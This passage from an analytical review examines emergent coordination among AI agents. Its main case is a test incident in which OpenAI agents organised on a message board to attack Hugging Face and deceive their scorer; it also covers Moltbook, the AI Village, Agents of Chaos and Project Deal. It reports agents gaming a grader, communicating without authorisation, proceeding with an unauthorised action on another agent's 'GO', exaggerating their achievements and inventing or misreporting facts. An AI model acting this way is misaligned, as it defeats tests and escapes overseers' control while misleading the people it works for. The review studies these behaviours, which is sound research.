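About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. It had a much larger budget for further work, so it asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them and let the newcomer take over the research. The new agent decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

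Agents that accepted this coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The two agents were copies of the same model with the same task, but they had different amounts of budget left, which gave one a reason to hand over to the other instead of competing for the same role. The difference came from OpenAI, but nobody had told either agent to lead, so the hierarchy was emergent. This may not be unique to OpenAI's models. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* reports that some models in the AI Village also appoint themselves leader.

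The agents also divided the work into "lanes". Some looked for security flaws, while others searched for passwords or concentrated on communication. This division of labour is weak evidence of specialisation, because the investigators did not measure how long agents stayed in one lane. After a breakthrough on 11 July, hundreds of agents quickly left other projects to join the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents whose participation the investigators tracked. They may have been following the majority, or each may have judged separately that the attack was now the most promising project.

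Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The stopped agents included all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but many ordinary participants had stopped too, so the fall does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

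As the board filled up, agents had trouble finding messages meant for them. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for its own messages and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently. A few minutes later, it tried to reply to a colleague's mailbox and found that the colleague did not have one. The colleague used the new mailbox after another five hours and later set up its own. Other agents then copied the arrangement, and by 13 July about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

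Unlike matching in the naming game, using a mailbox earned no reward, but mailboxes solved a practical problem for the agents that used them. They also spread through traces on the board, since an agent could see a mailbox and copy it without messaging its inventor.

Agents working on the same files developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. A "hold" was a request for others to wait, a "veto" blocked a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared item. In one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a particular file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate with a copy looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

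The rules also failed sometimes. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a hold. OpenAI describes a third complaining that another agent kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proved only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Agents that found the board after 13 July copied the practice from the messages already there.

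### Motives and free-riding

To find out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools could assign several motives to one agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
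| Obtaining passwords or systems for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined because they hoped to pass their own test. Only about a fifth mentioned helping others, although a method for deceiving the scorer would have helped all the agents.

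Outside this sample, agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own task. They rarely made explicit trades of one service for another, and many joined a project that was already under way. The threat of retaliation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the sharing.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, in which an agent would work only on its own task while urging others to do the research that everyone needed. A small share of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, and agents in general preferred work that would also help them, but the investigators did not count this as free-riding. However, they ran twelve searches for particular behaviours across the full set of transcripts, and none was specifically for free-riding. Agents may also have had little to gain from free-riding, because posting a discovery takes almost no effort and does not stop an agent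 from using it.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Several agents carried out experiments that could end their own runs or make them fail their tasks, even though the results would help only the agents still running. One agent announced a risky experiment after another had urged it to volunteer, then went silent, and its transcript ends there. Within minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

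The main coordinator had long-running agents recruit others for such experiments, usually ones with little budget left. Some recruiters pressed hard. One agent promised to take part but then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing to lose and that the results would save hundreds of others. The agent reasoned that its instinct was to avoid wasting its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to keep its promise. It decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

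Many of these agents considered themselves "poisoned". They had already seen the hidden code in a way they thought the scorer would detect, so they expected to fail whatever they did. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early. It agreed after others pressed it, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent that expects to fail anyway needs very little concern for others to give up its run. Suppose an experiment would end the agent's run but raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others, adding three passes on average. If the agent has only a 1% chance of passing, it gains by volunteering as long as it values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own. With a 50% chance, it would have to value another's pass at more than 1/6 of its own.

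Another agent's behaviour fits this reasoning. It proposed a risky experiment that other agents carried out. When its own turn came, it estimated that the experiment was more likely to ruin its result than to help, and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

Popular accounts have described such episodes as self-sacrifice in an "AI civilisation". In *De Tijd*, VUB professor Ann Dooms criticises this framing as anthropomorphic. The agents gave up a chance to pass a test, and the transcripts do not establish that they experienced this as a loss.

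### Rival explanations

OpenAI trains its models to start helper agents (subagents) and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that agents learned from this to communicate through improvised channels too, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

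Team training could explain why agents looked for partners. It is harder to explain why an agent would give up a run, since doing so in training would make it lose its own reward. One possible explanation is that OpenAI rewarded agents for their group's results. If so, the willingness to help would have come from central design, although nobody planned this particular collaboration.

*Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* compares such sacrifice to kin selection, in which a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if it saves enough relatives that carry the same gene. Copies of a model are like relatives because they share the same weights. An objection in the same discussion is that reinforcement learning strengthens decisions agents actually made rather than working on random mutations, so several copies would probably have to commit to a sacrifice together before training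 could reinforce it.

Agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it recognised that the next step against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it now had permission. Some agents, however, read the board and refused to take part. One agent dropped its proposal to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access after another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative.

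**Imitation of human solidarity.** The models may have learned from human writing to help colleagues and keep promises. The agents often referred to their "peers" and to altruism. *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports controlled tests of eight models, some of which refused a task because they considered shutting down another agent unethical. The clearest examples were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so concern for other agents is not limited to OpenAI's models. However, refusing to harm another agent differs from giving up one's own run to help it.

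**A common interest** could explain most of the sharing, since all the agents wanted to pass and one general method would have served them all. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* similarly argues that the agents acted as if nothing mattered except satisfying the grader. This explanation fits the motives in the table, but it cannot by itself account for an agent ending its own run, unless that agent also had little left to lose.

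These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different agents. Researchers could test them by giving agents harmless tasks in a sealed environment and changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training to work in teams | Remove this training from an otherwise identical model | Agents seek less contact and give up fewer runs |
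| Deference to requests | Have an agent request a sacrifice that would help nobody | Many agents agree anyway |
| Human solidarity | Describe the other agents as software processes instead of colleagues | Agents help less |
| Common interest | Give agents tasks with no solution in common | Agents share much less |
| Little left to lose | Give agents a good chance of passing | Few agents give up their runs |

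Investigators could partly test this with the existing transcripts by comparing how often poisoned agents and agents that still expected to pass agreed to risky experiments. They could also check whether the agents' answers depended more on the expected benefit or on pressure from recruiters. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The agent that cancelled its own experiment was weighing pros and cons, while the one that resumed after a "GO" seems to have been responding to an instruction.

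### Selected agents, one main model and AI analysts

The 1,200 agents on the board were a small and unusual part of the test. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, those on the board made up 6% of the total. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part if they had used more reasoning, which gave them more time to explore. The figures therefore show how persistent agents behaved when stuck, but are weak evidence of how often agents with solvable tasks would cooperate this way.

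About 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test with it. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found unplanned contact among copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

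Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the incident. The researchers found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which could make the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. They also could not rule out that the model had misled them.

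The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators had Sol trace 100 random messages, and it found the exact action that produced 93 of them and linked another six to a particular agent. The account of motives relies on the agents' written reasoning and has had no similar check.

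## Agents running together in public and commercial settings

The agents on OpenAI's message board were mostly copies of one model, and all worked for one company. In early 2026, agents belonging to thousands of people began to share a public website. Smaller projects have had agents with different models, memories or owners work together using real accounts and money. People can steer the agents in all these settings, so it is often hard to tell which behaviour came from the agents themselves.

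### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and over 150,000 agents registered within three days. The posts included claims of consciousness, attacks on humanity and the founding of a religion called Crustafarianism. Many commentators took this as a sign that agents were forming their own society.

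*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how easily people could have been behind the agents' posts on Moltbook. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Owners also wrote their agents' personality files and could tell them what to post.

Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by looking at timing. The software that runs Moltbook agents wakes each one at regular intervals of at least four hours to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

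CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap.

Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

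But an agent can post irregularly without human help. One that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time has a CoV of about 0.71, which counts as unclear. Outages have a larger effect. An agent that posts exactly every four hours but has one 44-hour gap among 20 gaps has a CoV of about 1.45, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February. In two short periods after it returned, 48% and then 39% of accounts counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% overall, so the result depends heavily on the period chosen. The method can also count a person's spam program as autonomous if it runs on a regular timer.

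The outage was also Li's main test of the method, since owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. Elsewhere Li says the opposite, that autonomous agents returned first, to explain the high autonomous share after the restart. The timing measure was unrelated to two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of posts and the profiles of the agents' owners.

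Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral topics and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence that humans started the topics, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first authors, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Posts attacking humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% after it. This could be because people stopped prompting them or because the topic went out of fashion.

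The evidence of human influence is better for two other patterns. Agents often wrote about "my human", but this pattern was not emergent, because the site's instructions had suggested that they share something they had helped their human with. Four accounts produced almost a third of the comments in the first part of Li's data, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, so automated scripts under common control probably produced what looked like a busy discussion.

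Li's evidence makes the religion and the manifestos unreliable as signs of emergent behaviour, though it does not prove that people started them. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) nevertheless describes the research literature as treating Moltbook as an objective, uninfluenced view of how agents organise themselves. That treatment is hard to defend because anyone could post as any agent on the site.

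Moltbook's groups seem to have had little lasting effect on their members. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' writing changed only modestly over time and that contact did not make agents more alike. It also found no lasting leaders or shared points of reference. The evidence on adaptation is mixed, however, because other work, cited in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), found that agents moved towards the kinds of content that received upvotes. Agents in the naming game did form conventions, but they earned points for matching, and Moltbook has no such reward.

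When one agent on Moltbook commented on another's post, the second agent commented on the first one's posts in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. The true rate is probably higher, because Li had the text of only 11.6% of all comments and would have missed many return comments.

### Roles in the AI Village

The AI Village brings together models from competing companies. Between April and December 2025, its organisers set 16 goals for a changing group drawn from 19 models. By 2026 the project had 27 agents running eight hours a day.

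For the first goal, raising money for charity, the agents divided the social media sites among themselves, but Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that this division soon collapsed. OpenAI's o1 took Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot. The organisers replaced o1 on the thirteenth day, so it had little chance to find another role. Its successor, o3, specialised in making images. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going, on Twitter. It also set up the fundraising page while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trying to do the same. The group raised almost $2,000, most of it through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work.

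Differences between models lasted longer than agreed roles. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's agents kept abandoning their goals to work on spreadsheets, Claude agents exaggerated their achievements, and Gemini agents assumed that systems were broken when they weren't. These habits are a kind of specialisation, but not a useful one. The Village ran only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory, so the habits may have come from what each agent had stored in memory rather than from the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded interface errors in its memory and came to expect more of them.

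Sharing information sometimes made the whole group perform worse. While the agents were organising an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent came to believe the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. Kozobarich describes a similar case. The agents offered a tool for checking welfare benefits to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. They recorded the reply as support for the tool, and later told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

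In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. The organisers also gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. This suggests that dividing the work brought little benefit, though Tekofsky gives no figures for the comparison.

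The observers judged all this mainly by reading. For the first goal, they automatically summarised 60 hours of recordings on five channels and looked for common themes. AI Digest, which runs the Village, warns that the Claude-written summaries in its public history may contain errors. Kozobarich followed the daily runs as an outside observer. None of them measured how long agents kept their roles, so "lasted" and "collapsed" are their impressions.

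People also shaped what the agents did. Visitors could talk to them in the chat until the organisers closed it partway through 2025. When the agents first chose their own goal, they wanted to write an interactive story. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says that staff hinted this was unambitious, and the agents then added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. In January 2026 the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as leader after a three-way tie, but they held the election only because the organisers had told them to.

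### Help and error among six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, memory files that lasted between conversations, and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two, called Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

Both of the main examples of mutual help involved Doug and Mira. In one, researchers prompted Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked it. The two then compared their systems and found another address that worked.

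In the other example, a researcher had separately asked both agents to move a file. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira, unprompted, that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying. This is not evidence that strangers' agents would help each other, because Doug and Mira had the same owner and the same model.

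Agents could pass on harmful instructions in the same way. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep it in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash followed them, at one point trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

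Two agents can also make each other too confident. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the chat account that had supposedly been taken over. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation. They would probably have reached the same conclusion even if the account really had been stolen.

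In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days and designed a coordination procedure that nobody had requested. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than Anthropic's group of agents needed on average to find one security flaw. The lack of a stopping point was a more serious problem than the token use.

These cases do not show how common such behaviour is, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. One agent refused repeated attempts to make it spread malicious instructions. People started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely pursued goals on their own initiative, even when told to act independently, though faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

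### Bargaining for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave people much less opportunity to steer the agents. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and bargained in a chat channel without consulting their owners. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

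Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. This random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much people gained from having the stronger model.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
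|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher (may be chance) |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher (may be chance) |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly 12% to 13% of the price on each side of a deal. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

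People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05, where 4 meant fair to both sides. But these averages could hide deals that were unfair to one side if others were unfair to the other. Participants also ranked their results from all four runs before learning which model they had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. The group was too small to establish that people cannot tell the difference.

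Both sides can gain from a sale, but every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The experiment shows that agents with different owners can reach agreements while one owner systematically gets less. It does not test for collusion like that seen in Vending-Bench Arena, and colleagues trading spare belongings have less reason to exploit one another than competing firms do.

### What field studies should measure

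Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a group of agents is a society only if the agents have their own objectives, follow common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time. In their view, no existing system fully meets all four conditions. Moltbook has enough agents, but its public posts do not show what owners told their agents to do. Project Deal's agents had separate objectives and made their own decisions, but there were only 69 of them and the market lasted a week.

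Lee and colleagues want researchers to study how agents trade, what they do when their interests conflict, when they deceive or break safety rules, and the outcomes for the whole group. They also propose making each of the four properties adjustable in experiments. For example, an experimenter could vary autonomy by changing which actions agents may take or how often the platform audits them. Running the same community under several settings would provide the comparison that Moltbook, the AI Village and *Agents of Chaos* mostly lack.

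Real settings include conditions that laboratory games leave out, such as websites that ban bots, charities that send polite rejections, and owners who want different things. But if researchers do not know who prompted an action, they have to infer it from indirect signs. Researchers studying German petrol stations, for example, had to infer which stations had bought pricing software. Li suggests testing the timing method on agents whose human prompting is already known. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a public simulation where users instruct and talk to agents. The paper estimates how closely users' instructions are associated with changes in their agents, and tests the agents' design in separate controlled experiments.
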